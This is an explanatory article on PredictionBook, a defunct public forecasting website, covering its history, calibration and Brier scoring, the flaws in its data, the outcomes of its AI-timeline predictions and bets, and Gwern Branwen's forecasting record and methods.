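# PredictionBook's record of AI predictions by Gwern and LessWrong users

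## What PredictionBook was and how its record was made

PredictionBook was a free website for recording predictions. A user wrote a statement about the future, assigned it a probability and gave the date by which the answer would be known. When the date came, someone marked the statement right or wrong, and the site added the result to a graph of how well that user's probabilities had matched outcomes. Trike Apps, a small Australian software firm, built the site. It also built and hosted LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and most of PredictionBook's users came from there. The most active user by far was Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for long essays on statistics, psychology and technology.

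Below, a *prediction* is a dated statement, and an *estimate* is the probability one user gave it at one time. One prediction could have a dozen estimates from a dozen people, so the two counts can differ a lot.

### Launch and slow growth

The site went online in 2008, according to the blogger niplav, quoted in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*. LessWrong's founder, Yudkowsky (2009), announced it to the forum's readers on 14 October 2009 in *Track your calibration*. Yudkowsky expected that it would be difficult to think up good short-term predictions and to continue when the results were discouraging, "as they probably will be". The hope was that people would use the site to challenge one another's numbers in public.

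According to Gwern's essay *Prediction Markets*, Gwern signed up in July 2010 and soon became the principal user. An early tally in the essay puts the site's total at a little over 4,258 predictions. More than 1,628 of them, well over a third, were Gwern's, and many of those were copied from forecasts people had made elsewhere. MrHen started LessWrong's wiki page on the site, *Predictionbook*. Its edit history gives undated totals of 1,900, then 3,100, then 8,374 predictions, the last alongside a count of more than 9,239 judged estimates.

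That is small for a site open to anyone on the internet. Users and developers politely blamed each other. Users said that pages took up to ten seconds to load and that they could not tell which button did what. The developers said they would invest in the site if traffic grew, but that so far its users didn't use it enough and the friends they told about it did not become regulars. One user who had entered more than a hundred predictions pointed out that the site needed improvements to attract more users, but nobody would make them until more people used it.

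Better software might not have been enough. Gwern compared writing down predictions to studying with flashcards, because the benefit takes years to arrive and being wrong is unpleasant in the meantime. Another LessWrong regular asked what the site offered over a text file on your computer, and the best answer anyone gave was the graph. A commenter under the 2009 announcement guessed that a typical newcomer would make fifteen predictions on the first day and ten in the following year, with zero the most common number for that year.

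The site improved somewhat in 2011, when a volunteer programmer spent about two days fixing bugs while Trike Apps made the database faster. Clearer Thinking's *Want to know how often you're right* (2018) still recommended it more than eight years after the announcement. By then the code was open to all. Trike Apps had been part of a group of companies called Investling, which merged into its sister company Bellroy, a maker of wallets and bags. Bellroy's *PredictionBook* page on the code-hosting service GitHub became the project's home.

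### One prediction, from entry to verdict

In 2020 a PredictionBook user predicted that coronavirus deaths in the Netherlands would pass 5,000 by the end of April. This ordinary entry shows most of how the site worked.

The first step was to word the prediction, and nobody vetted the wording. Gwern advised writing for a hostile reader who suspects the author of every partisan bias. His example was a prediction that "the globe" will warm by one degree Fahrenheit. It doesn't specify a deadline, whether the warming is an average or must happen everywhere, or who decides. The repaired version uses the next report of the UN's climate panel to settle the question. The Dutch prediction has a number and a deadline but no named source to settle it, and a count of deaths among patients who had tested positive could differ from a count of all deaths above the usual level.

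Next came the "known on" date, here the end of April, which put the prediction in a queue of upcoming ones where other users could find it. Then the author gave a probability in whole percentage points, so users read 100% as anything above about 99.5%, as Gwern explained to a puzzled reader. This rounding hardly matters for elections, but it matters more for remote possibilities, because a user who gave something one chance in a thousand and another who gave it one in three hundred both had to enter 0% or 1%.

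Other people could then add their own estimates, with a short comment. After the deadline, any user could press a button to judge the prediction right or wrong, and that one verdict determined the score of everyone who had given an estimate. There was more than one attempt to judge the Dutch prediction, so it has more than one possible resolution date. Anyone measuring its time horizon, the gap between estimate and outcome, has to pick one.

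### Calibration and the Brier score

The graph on each user's page showed calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. Bellroy gives the example of a user who is 60% sure of some things and 90% sure of others. If that user is well calibrated, about 60% of the first group happen and about 90% of the second. A user whose 90% predictions come true only 70% of the time is overconfident, and one whose 90% predictions come true 99% of the time is underconfident.

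The graph doesn't mean much until many predictions have been judged. In the discussion of Gwern's essay, one user worried that their predictions above 50% seemed to come true about 88% of the time, whatever probability they had given. Gwern replied that with only eight to eleven judged predictions in each band, this could easily be luck. Even a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent predictions at 70% will see nine or ten come true about 15% of the time.

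Calibration also does not measure how much a forecaster knows. A person who knows nothing can be perfectly calibrated on yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin to choose a side and always saying 50%. Forecasters use the Brier score to reward knowledge as well as calibration. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

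Suppose a user gives 80% to something that then doesn't happen. The penalty is the square of the gap between 0.80 and 0, which is 0.64. A more sceptical user who gave it 5% gets a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025. If it had happened, the first user's penalty would have been 0.04 and the second's 0.9025. A prediction of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If a user's real belief is q and the user enters p, the cost they should expect is

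q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on what the user enters. The first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so users get the best expected score by entering what they believe.

Calibration and Brier score can disagree. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave all ten a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gave 90% to the five that happened and 10% to the other five is technically underconfident, but has a better Brier score of 0.01, and most people would prefer this forecaster's advice.

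### How the design shaped the data

All of this assumes that the verdicts are right and that the estimates are honest guesses made in advance. PredictionBook did not enforce either.

Judging was the weakest part. Each prediction had one verdict for everyone, which worked for elections but not for first-person predictions. If one user wrote "I will lose 5 pounds before January 1" and others joined in with their own weight in mind, the site could still record only one answer. Users reported verdicts switching between right and wrong as each person judged the prediction for themselves. Several people also accidentally judged events that were years away, because the early design put the judging buttons where newcomers expected to submit an estimate.

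A display fault made some early estimates on PredictionBook wrong. The site showed an estimate of 1% as "99% against", and the programmer who later fixed this warned that almost everyone had made mistakes because of it, entering 99% when they meant 1%. If the event did not happen, that mistake raises the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.98. A few dozen such mistakes would make the site's early users look like much worse forecasters than they were.

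Other errors inflated users' scores. One user found that comments attached to a verdict disappeared, and began entering an extra estimate to have somewhere to explain the verdict. The user admitted that this made the score unfair, since anyone who already knows the answer can enter 0% or 100% and always be right. A careful analyst would drop estimates made after the outcome was known, but the recorded dates are not always good enough to identify them.

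Users could also see each other's estimates before making their own, so the estimates on a prediction are not independent judgements. One user who felt pulled towards the existing numbers asked for an option to hide them, and was told that the site was mostly in maintenance mode. Others liked seeing the estimates because other people's opinions are evidence.

Predictions with several deadlines cause a related problem. Users often made separate predictions about whether something would happen within a month, a year or five years, and the site later added a way to group them. If someone gives 80% to each of five deadlines and the event never happens, the graph shows one mistake as five misses. When a reader raised this, Gwern asked whether the sets wouldn't eventually balance out. The reply was that they would, but only over a very long time.

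Many predictions concerned the user's own life, such as whether they would finish an essay by Friday. Making such a prediction can change the outcome. One new user said that the prospect of a prediction being "judged false" had helped them stop putting off a task on at least three occasions. This effect is useful to the user, but it makes these predictions a poor test of foresight. The site had no tags for years, so personal predictions were mixed with those about elections or technology. Finding older predictions on a given subject requires searching their wording.

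Users could also make predictions private, so that only they could see them. At least one active user made all of theirs private to avoid the confusion over judging. The public record therefore contains only the predictions people were willing to show, and it may over-represent those that let people say "I told you so", though nobody can measure by how much.

PredictionBook offered no money, no prizes and no ranking of its users. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked for long-range forecasts and found that competitions and betting markets attract people who want quick feedback, because contestants want to qualify for something and traders don't want their capital locked up for years. PredictionBook users risked nothing by entering a prediction about 2040, so the site collected long-range predictions that are scarce elsewhere. But users also had nothing at stake if they entered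 a prediction after only a few seconds' thought.

### Retirement

Metaculus, which opened in 2015, became the larger public forecasting site. It moderates questions before they open, awards points for accuracy, and drew a sustained community, which PredictionBook never had. But when PredictionBook's maintainers eventually wanted to stop, they sent their users somewhere other than Metaculus.

On 12 July 2023, the developer adam-binks told PredictionBook's maintainers on GitHub about Fatebook, a new site for tracking personal predictions that was partly inspired by PredictionBook (*Notice of related project*, 2023). The head of the team at Bellroy, posting as michaelwebb76, replied with some relief. Bellroy was moving away from Ruby on Rails, the software framework PredictionBook was built on, and had few developers left who could keep the site secure. He had already meant to look for a new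 maintainer that year. He encouraged users to try Fatebook and said he would like to move the active ones there, make PredictionBook read-only and archive the project. He gave no specific timeline, but doubted that his team would have the skills to keep the site updated for more than about another twelve months.

The practical work took about three weeks and exposed flaws in the data. A user called brunoparga moved his predictions to Fatebook and found that grouped ones had lost the part they shared, so some showed only a date and no event. The two developers fixed that. PredictionBook's API also did not include the date each prediction was judged, so Fatebook had estimated it from the deadline or the last update. The maintainer added the missing field and a button for exporting predictions as a spreadsheet file. In early August brunoparga was still reporting predictions that he could not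 judge on the site, and the maintainer fixed that too, so PredictionBook was in use at least until then.

Bellroy archived PredictionBook's code on 10 January 2024, which marked the end of work on the program. The website may have stopped accepting predictions on a different day, since nobody set a date for that in the GitHub exchange. The archived code is still public on Bellroy's GitHub page, and anyone can reuse it, but it doesn't include the predictions. Those survive in users' exports, in whatever people moved to Fatebook, and in copies that researchers took from the public pages while the site was running.

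Fatebook keeps predictions private unless the user chooses to share them, so it does not continue PredictionBook's public record in the same way. *Introducing Fatebook* describes how a user types a question, gets an email when it is time to settle it, and can answer yes, no or "ambiguous". The "ambiguous" option would have prevented many arguments on PredictionBook.

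## The AI predictions and how they came out

Some of PredictionBook's AI predictions had deadlines about a hundred years away. In about 2011 a LessWrong user counted twelve long-range AI predictions that Gwern had given estimates for, and mentioned two, general AI by 2018 and by 2030. General AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, unlike a program built for one task such as chess.

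The count came up in an argument about calibration. Gwern had said that after more than 1,100 predictions, at least 240 of them judged, he saw no subject on which he did unusually well or badly. The other user pointed out that he could hardly have noticed a problem with AI when almost none of his AI predictions had come due. Of the two that the user named, one has since come due and failed, and the other has about four years left.

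### Copied from other people's lists

Many of the site's technology predictions came from other collections, which Gwern searched for anything precise enough to judge. These included Long Bets, where people back long-range predictions with money that goes to charity, and FutureTimeline, a list of expected technological milestones without probabilities or any check on which had come true. He also used WrongTomorrow, which tracked pundits' predictions until its owner shut it down, and a list by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke.

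LessWrong's New Year threads were another source. The first, *New Year's Predictions Thread*, asked for predictions about 2010 and the decade after it. A year later, a commenter on *Shouldn't we also review how accurate last year's predictions were?* reported adding about 90 predictions from various New Year lists to PredictionBook. *New Year’s Prediction Thread (2012)* invited "daring predictions about the future of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and its author planned to put most of the answers on PredictionBook.

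When a user copied a prediction from someone else, the prediction could fail even though the user's estimate was good. For example, if a futurist predicted a thinking machine by 2018 and Gwern copied the prediction and gave it a 3% chance, Gwern's estimate was good even though the prediction failed. Lists of technological milestones also tend to be optimistic, so a user could get a decent score by doubting everything on them. Often there were no estimates from other users for comparison. After importing the Long Bets collection, Gwern complained that he saw almost none from other LessWrong users.

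Some predictions in the threads were also too vague to settle. One user in the 2010 thread was 90% confident that films would cross the "uncanny valley" within ten years, meaning that computer-generated people would stop looking slightly wrong. The same user gave humanoid robots a 1% chance of doing so. The user didn't specify a test for either prediction, and two viewers could easily disagree about whether a film had succeeded.

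### The predictions and bets

The table lists the AI predictions that can be documented, along with two bets Gwern offered outside the site. A dash means no probability is on record.

| Statement | Who and when | Probability | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI by 2018 | On PredictionBook by about 2011; Gwern gave an estimate | – | 2018 | Wrong |
| General AI by 2030 | On PredictionBook by about 2011; Gwern gave an estimate | – | 2030 | Open |
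| General AI will not be made in 2011 | A LessWrong user, in the thread for 2011; possibly copied to PredictionBook | 90%; another user gave 97.5% | End of 2011 | Right |
| A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Inventor Ray Kurzweil, against software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, on Long Bets; almost certainly copied to PredictionBook | – | End of 2029 | Open |
| The first AI will be a brain emulation | Bet Gwern offered to the economist Robin Hanson, October 2016 | Gwern: under 10% | None | Unsettled |
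| Mira Murati will still be OpenAI's chief technology officer, or higher | Bet between Gwern and an anonymous AI researcher, March 2024 | Even odds | End of 2025 | Wrong; Gwern won |

Only one of the AI predictions known to have been on PredictionBook has reached its deadline, and people's estimates for it are missing, so there is too little data to measure anyone's skill at forecasting AI.

### General AI in 2011, 2018 and 2030

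One LessWrong user gave a 90% chance that nobody would build general AI in 2011. Others objected that the remaining 10% was too high. One wrote that they would have quite different priorities if they believed the risk was anywhere near that high. Another suggested 97.5% instead of 90%.

No general AI appeared, so both forecasts, 90% and 97.5% against it, favored the correct outcome. Their Brier penalties are 0.01 and about 0.0006. The critics were probably right, but the outcome is weak evidence for their view, because even if the chance of general AI had been 10%, it would not have appeared nine times out of ten.

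The outside forecasts cited in the thread varied a lot. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 95% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2045. His forecast peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028, so general AI by 2018 would have been early even by his estimate. In a survey of 26 contributors to a report backed by the US National Science Foundation, the median date for a machine equivalent to the human brain was 2085. One commenter guessed that a representative group of experts would put the chance of roughly human-level AI by 2045 at more than 5% but less than 50%.

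Nobody in the discussion defined general AI, but someone asked whether MC-AIXI counted. MC-AIXI was a small working program based on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that would need unlimited computing power. One answer was "roughly, no". Another was that, with enough computing power, it would be a very silly general AI and would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened.

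The lack of a definition made no difference in 2018, when no system came close, but it could matter a great deal for the 2030 prediction. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but writing software is only part of the intellectual work people do.

Two careful people could therefore look at the same machine in 2030 and disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

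### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is much better specified. In a Turing test, judges talk with a computer and with people, and the computer passes if the judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would.

It was the first bet on Long Bets. Gwern imported every open bet with a fixed date from that site, so this one was almost certainly on PredictionBook too.

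The rules require an organised test, and someone has to run it in time for Kurzweil to win. A chatbot that fools people in ordinary conversation isn't enough. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, each session has at least three trials, and each trial is a set of interviews followed by a vote of the judges. Manifold is a site where people trade on predictions with play money, and its market on the bet pays out only when the Long Now Foundation, the non-profit behind Long Bets, announces a winner.

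The bet is still open, and forecasters have generally favoured Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 of them put the probability at 85%. Manifold's traders put it at 60%. Neither figure is dated, so they may differ only because they were taken at different times.

A related Metaculus question asks when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The middle forecast was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. If the bet required a test that hard, Kurzweil's chance of winning would be only a little better than even. The 85% makes sense if forecasters expect the bet's test to be easier. Metaculus users also gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but that could still be too late for the 2030 prediction.

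### Several deadlines, one event

The LessWrong user said that Gwern's twelve AI predictions were strongly correlated, meaning that one long wait for general AI can make a whole series of predictions fail together. The predictions overlap because a machine that arrives by 2018 has also arrived by 2030.

Suppose that in 2011 a cautious forecaster assigns 2 percentage points of probability to general AI arriving in each coming year, and a bolder one assigns 4. The cautious forecaster then gives it a 16% chance of arriving by the end of 2018, and the bolder one gives it 32%. It doesn't arrive, an outcome to which they had given chances of 84% and 68%. This favours the cautious forecaster by a ratio of 0.84 to 0.68, or about 1.24, which is very weak evidence. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now be about 55% confident in the cautious one.

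If both had also made predictions for 2014 and 2016, those would have failed too, but they would add no information, because if there was no general AI by the end of 2018, there was none in 2014 or 2016 either. A careless scorer who treated the three failures as independent would multiply three ratios and get about 1.57. With a separate prediction for every month, the same mistake would make the cautious forecaster look far better than the evidence supports.

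It is also a mistake to assume that the chances for single years are independent. One reader of the 2011 thread took the 10% chance of general AI that year to imply a chance of more than 70% before 2020. Nine years at 10% would give 61% if they were independent, but they need not be. Another user gave an odd counterexample in which someone is 89% sure that general AI is impossible, and 90% sure that if it is possible it will arrive in 2011. This person gives general AI about a 10% chance of arriving in 2011 and only an 11% chance of ever arriving.

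If 2011 then passes without the event, the same person should cut the 11% to about 1%. Most people had spread their probability over a longer period, so one year without the event should change their estimates much less.

### What to believe as the years pass

Gwern recommends a "hope function" for working out how much less confident to be that an event will happen as time passes. The forecaster first estimates how likely the event is ever to happen and the last date by which it could, then calculates how confident to be after each year without it. Gwern found this useful for AI, which may or may not arrive. People should somehow be changing their minds about it with each year that it doesn't.

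The usual illustration is a lost letter that you are 80% sure is in one of a desk's eight drawers, with a 10% chance for each. If you open the first drawer and it is empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 78%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 11%, because there are fewer places left to look.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in early 2011 you give general AI a 20% chance of never arriving and an 80% chance of arriving between 2011 and 2050, spread evenly at 2% a year. By the end of 2018, eight years have passed without it, so 16 of your original 100 percentage points are gone. Of the 84 that remain, 64 are on the years up to 2050 and 20 are on never. The new chance of general AI by 2050 is 64/84, or 76%.

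The chance by 2030 falls further, from 40% to 24/84, or 29%, since eight of the twenty years are over. But the chance for the next year alone rises from 2% to 2/84, or 2.4%. In general, if you started with a probability P spread evenly over N years, then after k empty years it should be

P(1 − k/N) / (1 − Pk/N).

By the end of 2026 the same person would be at 71% for 2050, 12% for 2030 and 2.9% for the following year.

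A LessWrong discussion from November 2011, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, asked when people should start to lose confidence. The first reply, apparently by Gwern, assumed a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2000 and 2100, spread evenly over those years. Eleven years without AI lower that chance only to 88.9%, and fifty years lower it to about 82%. He thought this weakened the common criticism that AI researchers who wrongly expected AI decades ago should not still expect it. Unless they had been very confident of an early date, its absence should have lowered their confidence only a little.

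Another commenter also started from a 90% chance that AI ever arrives, but tried different assumptions about timing. In one, the arrival date follows a bell curve centered on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. In another, AI could arrive at any time, after an average wait of fifty years. In a third, it needs five breakthroughs in a row, which together take fifty years on average. The table shows the chance that AI ever arrives under each assumption, if it has not arrived by the year shown.

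| No AI by | Even spread, 2000–2100 | Bell curve around 2050 | Any time, average wait 50 years | Five breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86% | 90% | 83% | 88% |
| 2050 | 82% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| 2070 | 73% | 17% | 69% | 61% |
| 2099 | 8% | 0.03% | 55% | 22% |

The choice of probability distribution makes little difference up to 2050 but a large difference afterwards, because someone who was sure that AI would come around 2050 would have little reason to still expect it in 2070. The choice can also determine whether a year without AI raises or lowers the estimate for the next year. With an even spread, each year without AI raises the chance that it will arrive in the next. If AI, assuming it is possible, has the same chance of arriving every year no matter how long it has already taken, a year without it slightly lowers the next year's estimate, because AI is now a little more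 likely to be impossible.

The main limitation of all these calculations is that they depend only on how much time has passed, so they would give the same answers if AI research had stopped in 2011. Several people in the discussion saw this problem but disagreed about what should count as progress. One listed things computers could already do, including playing chess, answering questions in ordinary language and steering around pedestrians, but argued that none of this was much evidence about general AI. Another asked whether the success of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, should raise the estimate, and whether the lack of 10-gigahertz processors should lower it.

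Evidence of progress can easily raise the chance of general AI by a given date more than the passage of time lowers it. In the invented example, the passage of time alone leaves a 12% chance, at the end of 2026, that general AI will arrive by 2030. If you think the recent advances in AI are four times as likely in a world where general AI arrives by 2030 as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise from 8:60 to 32:60, and the chance rises from 12% to 35%. The factor of four is hard to justify, and the hope function provides no way to do so.

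### Gwern's two AI bets

Gwern's public ledger lists 21 bets that he made, offered or tried to arrange. Two are about AI, and the rest cover subjects from elections to online drug markets.

In October 2016 Gwern offered Hanson a bet on whether the first AI would be an "upload", a computer emulation of a particular human brain. Hanson had long taken this route to AI seriously, while Gwern gave it less than a 10% chance. Gwern would have paid $1,000 if the first AI was an emulation and collected $100 if it was not. At those odds, the bet was worth making only if he put the probability of an emulation below one in eleven, about 9%.

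Hanson does not seem to have accepted. The ledger has "No?" in the acceptance column and no expiry date. Gwern's side looks strong today, because companies build the leading AI systems by training them on data, not by copying anyone's brain. But the two would first have had to agree on what counts as the first AI, a difficulty the 2030 prediction also has.

The other bet was real and had a clear answer. In March 2024 an anonymous AI researcher bet Gwern $1,000 at even odds that Mira Murati would still be at OpenAI, as chief technology officer or higher, at the end of 2025. Murati announced her resignation on 25 September 2024, and Gwern won more than fifteen months before the deadline. Accepting even odds made sense only if he thought she was more likely than not to leave or lose her rank. He made a good call about one executive, but that says little about how well he could predict the technology.

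## Gwern's own record and methods

Gwern described what he had learned from the site in *1001 PredictionBook Nights*, which he posted on LessWrong in 2011 and later folded into the longer essay *Prediction Markets*. He counted about 1,628 predictions as his own, of which a little over 383 had been judged, so his conclusions about his own accuracy rest on about a quarter of his predictions. These figures probably date from late 2011 or early 2012, because he had about 1,070 predictions in mid-2011 and reported 1,889 in a later comment.

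### What he predicted

Very little of this was about AI. The largest group, more than 207 predictions, concerned unreleased films and comics in the Japanese series *Evangelion*. New instalments gave Gwern a rare chance to test his theories about what the story meant. He also made predictions about Bitcoin, US elections, a Harry Potter fan novel and how much of his fortune Steve Jobs would leave to charity. He built a statistical model of how long each Google product would survive, adjusted its five-year figures by intuition and registered the results so that he could later see whether the intuition had helped.

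Some of Gwern's predictions were part of experiments on himself. In a blind trial of the stimulant Adderall, he guessed each day whether he had taken the drug or a placebo, which gave him 16 predictions. He wrote in *What are you working on?*, a LessWrong thread from mid-2011, that he planned to enter the guesses on PredictionBook after the trial ended. If he did, the dates on the site can't show that he guessed before learning the answers.

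He also often judged his own predictions. For years he forecast which student projects in the programming language Haskell would succeed, but he kept the 2010 and 2011 forecasts off PredictionBook because people had accused him of judging subjectively. When Gwern (2011) announced the 2011 results on a Haskell mailing list, he wrote that the projects had gone much as he predicted, "but then I *would* say that, wouldn't I?" He still registered his 2012 and 2013 forecasts on PredictionBook.

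### Was he well calibrated?

Gwern writes that he was at first overconfident in predictions he gave 95% or more, and underconfident in those between 60% and 90%. He lists this among his "subjective impressions" and adds that he thinks he has learned the lesson, though he would need many more predictions for the graph to show it.

A reader of the mid-2011 thread had found something different in the same graph. The table gives that reader's figures for Gwern and for PredictionBook as a whole.

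| Probability given | Came true, Gwern | Came true, whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 50s | 41% | 37% |
| 60s | 51% | 58% |
| 70s | 60% | 58% |
| 80s | 86% | 70% |
| 90s | 92% | 79% |
| 100% | 93% | about 80% |

Gwern was better calibrated than the site in every band except the 60s. He was overconfident in the 70s, where his estimates must average at least 70% but only 60% of the predictions came true. He was also overconfident in the 50s and 60s, while his estimates in the 80s and 90s look about right. These figures therefore don't show underconfidence between 60% and 90%. They agree with the other account only at the very top, where 7% of the predictions he called certain were wrong.

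Gwern first replied that the reader was probably misreading the graph. Then he looked again and realised that he had been aiming for a flat line, when perfect calibration is a diagonal. "Have I been misreading the graphs this entire time?" he asked. The essay was published after this exchange and still includes the claim about underconfidence. Perhaps newly judged predictions had changed the results by then, or perhaps he had kept his old impression. With about 300 judged predictions spread over six bands, a ten-point shortfall in one band could easily be due to chance, though three in a row are harder to explain that way.

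The thread also shows how he arrived at many of his probabilities. When he knew little about a prediction, especially one that another user had made about their own life, he took that user's estimate and moved it towards 50%, because he thought people tend to be overconfident. The whole-site column suggests that this correction was sensible. Part of his record therefore measures how well he adjusted other people's estimates rather than how much he knew about the subject.

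There is little later evidence of Gwern's calibration. He scored −3 on a calibration quiz around 2012, meaning that his average confidence was three percentage points below his share of correct answers, so he was slightly underconfident, though only on quiz questions. Years later Katja Grace, who had kept her own record in a spreadsheet, wrote in *calibration of a thousand predictions* that the few PredictionBook users she could find with over a thousand predictions were "not hugely worse" than she was, but she doesn't name them. Gwern's essay has no newer calibration figures from the site.

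### The Good Judgment Project

A better check comes from a tournament in which other people wrote the questions and judged the answers. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had five teams compete to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with college degrees and paid them $150 a season. Gwern saw a notice on LessWrong and joined.

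| Season | Gwern's rank in his group | Position from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2011–12) | 28 of 204 | 14% |
| 2 | 184 of 245 | 75% |
| 3 | He never saw a result | – |
| 4 (2014–15) | 41 of 343 | 12% |

In a LessWrong comment, Gwern gave his rank for one year as 50 of 206, which would be the top 24%. He also mentioned a typing mistake, and the essay describes one in the first season, so he probably meant that season. One of the two figures may be provisional, but both put him in the top quarter.

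In the first season, Gwern meant to bet that Robert Mugabe would stay in office in Zimbabwe for the next month but entered the opposite by mistake. He also lost 200 units of play money betting against a lethal confrontation in the seas off China. Late in the period, a Chinese fishing captain killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the sponsors counted it as a lethal confrontation. The organisers conceded that the killing had little geopolitical significance and that many of their best forecasters had also lost on the question.

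Gwern blames his poor second season on a new trading interface, which he disliked so much that he mostly stopped taking part. This is plausible, though a forecaster with a bad result would want to believe it. His two finishes near the top eighth are good evidence of skill at short-range geopolitical questions. But the results clearly also depended a lot on effort and, in the first season, on the size of his bets, because that season's ranking was based on play-money earnings.

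His bets with individuals are less informative, because the ledger marks only six of the 21 as accepted. He won four of those and lost two. One of the losses was a reasonable bet, even though he expected to lose it. In 2017 he thought there was a 17% chance that Donald Trump would no longer be president at the start of 2019, and he staked about 0.018 bitcoin to win 0.1. At those odds, he needed only about a 15% chance of winning to break even.

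### How he chose a probability

Gwern's first rule is to start from the base rate, meaning how often this kind of thing has happened before. His example is a prediction from 2011 that another nuclear accident as bad as Chernobyl or Fukushima, both rated level 7 on the international scale, would happen by the end of 2020. With Fukushima in the news, a gut estimate might be 50% or 60%. But those were the only two such accidents in more than forty years, or about one every twenty. Over nine years that gives

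1 − (19/20)⁹ ≈ 37%,

which he rounds to 40%. From there a forecaster can go down for new safety measures or up for ageing plants.

No level-7 accident happened by the deadline. The calculation still improves on the gut estimate, but it relies on very little data, and its forty-year window ends with an accident because that accident prompted the question. Someone doing the same calculation just before Fukushima would have counted one accident in forty years and got 20%. Gwern's advice to try several base rates partly addresses this problem.

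For predictions about oneself, Gwern recommends looking at one's own habits and history. He cites an experiment by Osberg and Shrauger (1986) in which people who thought about their own dispositions got 74% of their predictions right, compared with 69% for people given no instructions and 66% for people who thought about base rates in the general population. The difference between 69% and 66% could be chance, but it doesn't support using population figures for personal predictions.

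The second method is to ask what a prediction implies about the present. In November 2011 someone predicted that by 2025 a person would be confirmed to have lived to 130. Gwern was hopeful about anti-ageing research and gave it 3%. Then he noticed that anyone aged 130 in 2025 would already be 116. The oldest living person, Besse Cooper, was 115, so the prediction could not come true. The mistake would hardly have affected his Brier score, since giving 3% to something that doesn't happen adds a penalty of only 0.0009.

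The method also works when a prediction is merely far-fetched. Another user predicted that by 2020 at least half of Chinese babies would have had embryo selection or genetic manipulation to raise their intelligence. That would involve at least nine million pregnancies a year and require hundreds of thousands of doctors and technicians, who take years to train. A programme on that scale would have had to be well under way when the user made the prediction, and Gwern knew of no such programme.

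Thirdly, he splits a scenario into the steps it needs. One user gave 80% to a story in which Barack Obama wins re-election, Hillary Clinton brokers a peace deal between Israel and the Palestinians, and this makes her president in 2016. Gwern counts six steps:

1. Obama wins again.
2. There is a Middle East peace deal.
3. The deal creates two states.
4. Clinton runs in 2016.
5. She wins the Democratic nomination.
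6. She wins the election.

For the whole story to have an 80% chance of happening, each step would need an average chance of about 96%, given the steps before it. If each step had a 60% chance, which is generous, the whole story would have less than a 5% chance. The peace deal did not happen, and Clinton lost the election.

Gwern warns that splitting a prediction into steps can make the estimate too low. People rarely give any step more than 99%, so a forecaster who invents enough steps can make anything look unlikely. He quotes a joke by Steven Kaas, another LessWrong writer, that walking needs dozens of muscles to work together, so anyone who thinks they can walk is committing a fallacy. Fifty muscles at 99% each would give only a 61% chance of being able to walk.

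His own treatment of Clinton's chances may have this fault. In 2012 he reasoned that she had to leave her post as secretary of state, run, win the nomination and then win the election, and he put her chances at "perhaps a few percent". If the general election was roughly a coin flip, his estimate implies less than about a 10% chance that she would be nominated, and she was. One outcome can't prove the estimate wrong, but she completed the first three steps, which he had treated as doubtful.

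Considering alternatives one at a time can similarly lead you to give them too much probability in total. Suppose someone asks you about an Israeli air attack on Iran, then covert action, then an American air attack. You say 15%, 5% and 15%, which gives a 35% chance of some kind of attack. If you had first asked whether there would be any attack at all, you might have put "no" at 80% or more and divided the rest among the alternatives. Gwern recommends making your own full list before hearing anyone else's and checking that the probabilities add up to 100%.

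### Misses and costs

Gwern gave a 5% chance to the ratings agency Standard & Poor's downgrading US government debt in 2011, and the agency downgraded it that August. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so his forecast may not have been a mistake. He was struck that commentators who had readily cited the top rating began to bring up the agencies' poor record in the housing crash only after the downgrade. Because his 5% was on record, he couldn't pretend that he had seen the downgrade coming.

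Gwern regards another miss as a real error of judgement. A LessWrong user resolved to stay off the forum for five years, and Gwern was optimistic that he would succeed, against the advice of other predictors. The user was back within a month. Gwern thinks he would have given a resolution about drinking or smoking a 10% or 20% chance, and that he was too kind because this was a fellow forum member trying to sort out his life. He was also far too optimistic about the betting site Intrade, which stopped trading in March 2013.

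Many predictions took Gwern seconds, but others needed a good deal of research. He also found that most of his beliefs were too vague to test. He calls the work "personally costly" and justifies it partly because others could practise on the predictions he had written. He thinks it made him less prone to hindsight bias and more sceptical of pundits, and that he stopped underestimating how long his own projects would take. These are his own impressions, with no comparison to how he would have changed without keeping records.

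### Predictions that change behaviour

A commenter under the essay objected that accuracy is sometimes the wrong test. Suppose I bet you $100 at even odds that I will lose ten pounds this month, and the bet raises my chance of success from 10% to 40%. I should expect to lose $20, but the extra motivation may be worth that to me. My offering the bet therefore doesn't show that I think I will probably succeed. The commenter suggested that Gwern compare the predictions that affect behaviour with those that don't.

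There is some evidence that making a prediction can have this effect. Gwern cites a randomised trial in which researchers asked half the patients to predict whether they would accept a hepatitis B vaccination. Asking raised the number who got vaccinated among patients who saw large obstacles to doing so. Gwern noticed no such effect on his own resolutions, but he didn't track it carefully and made few predictions about routine tasks.

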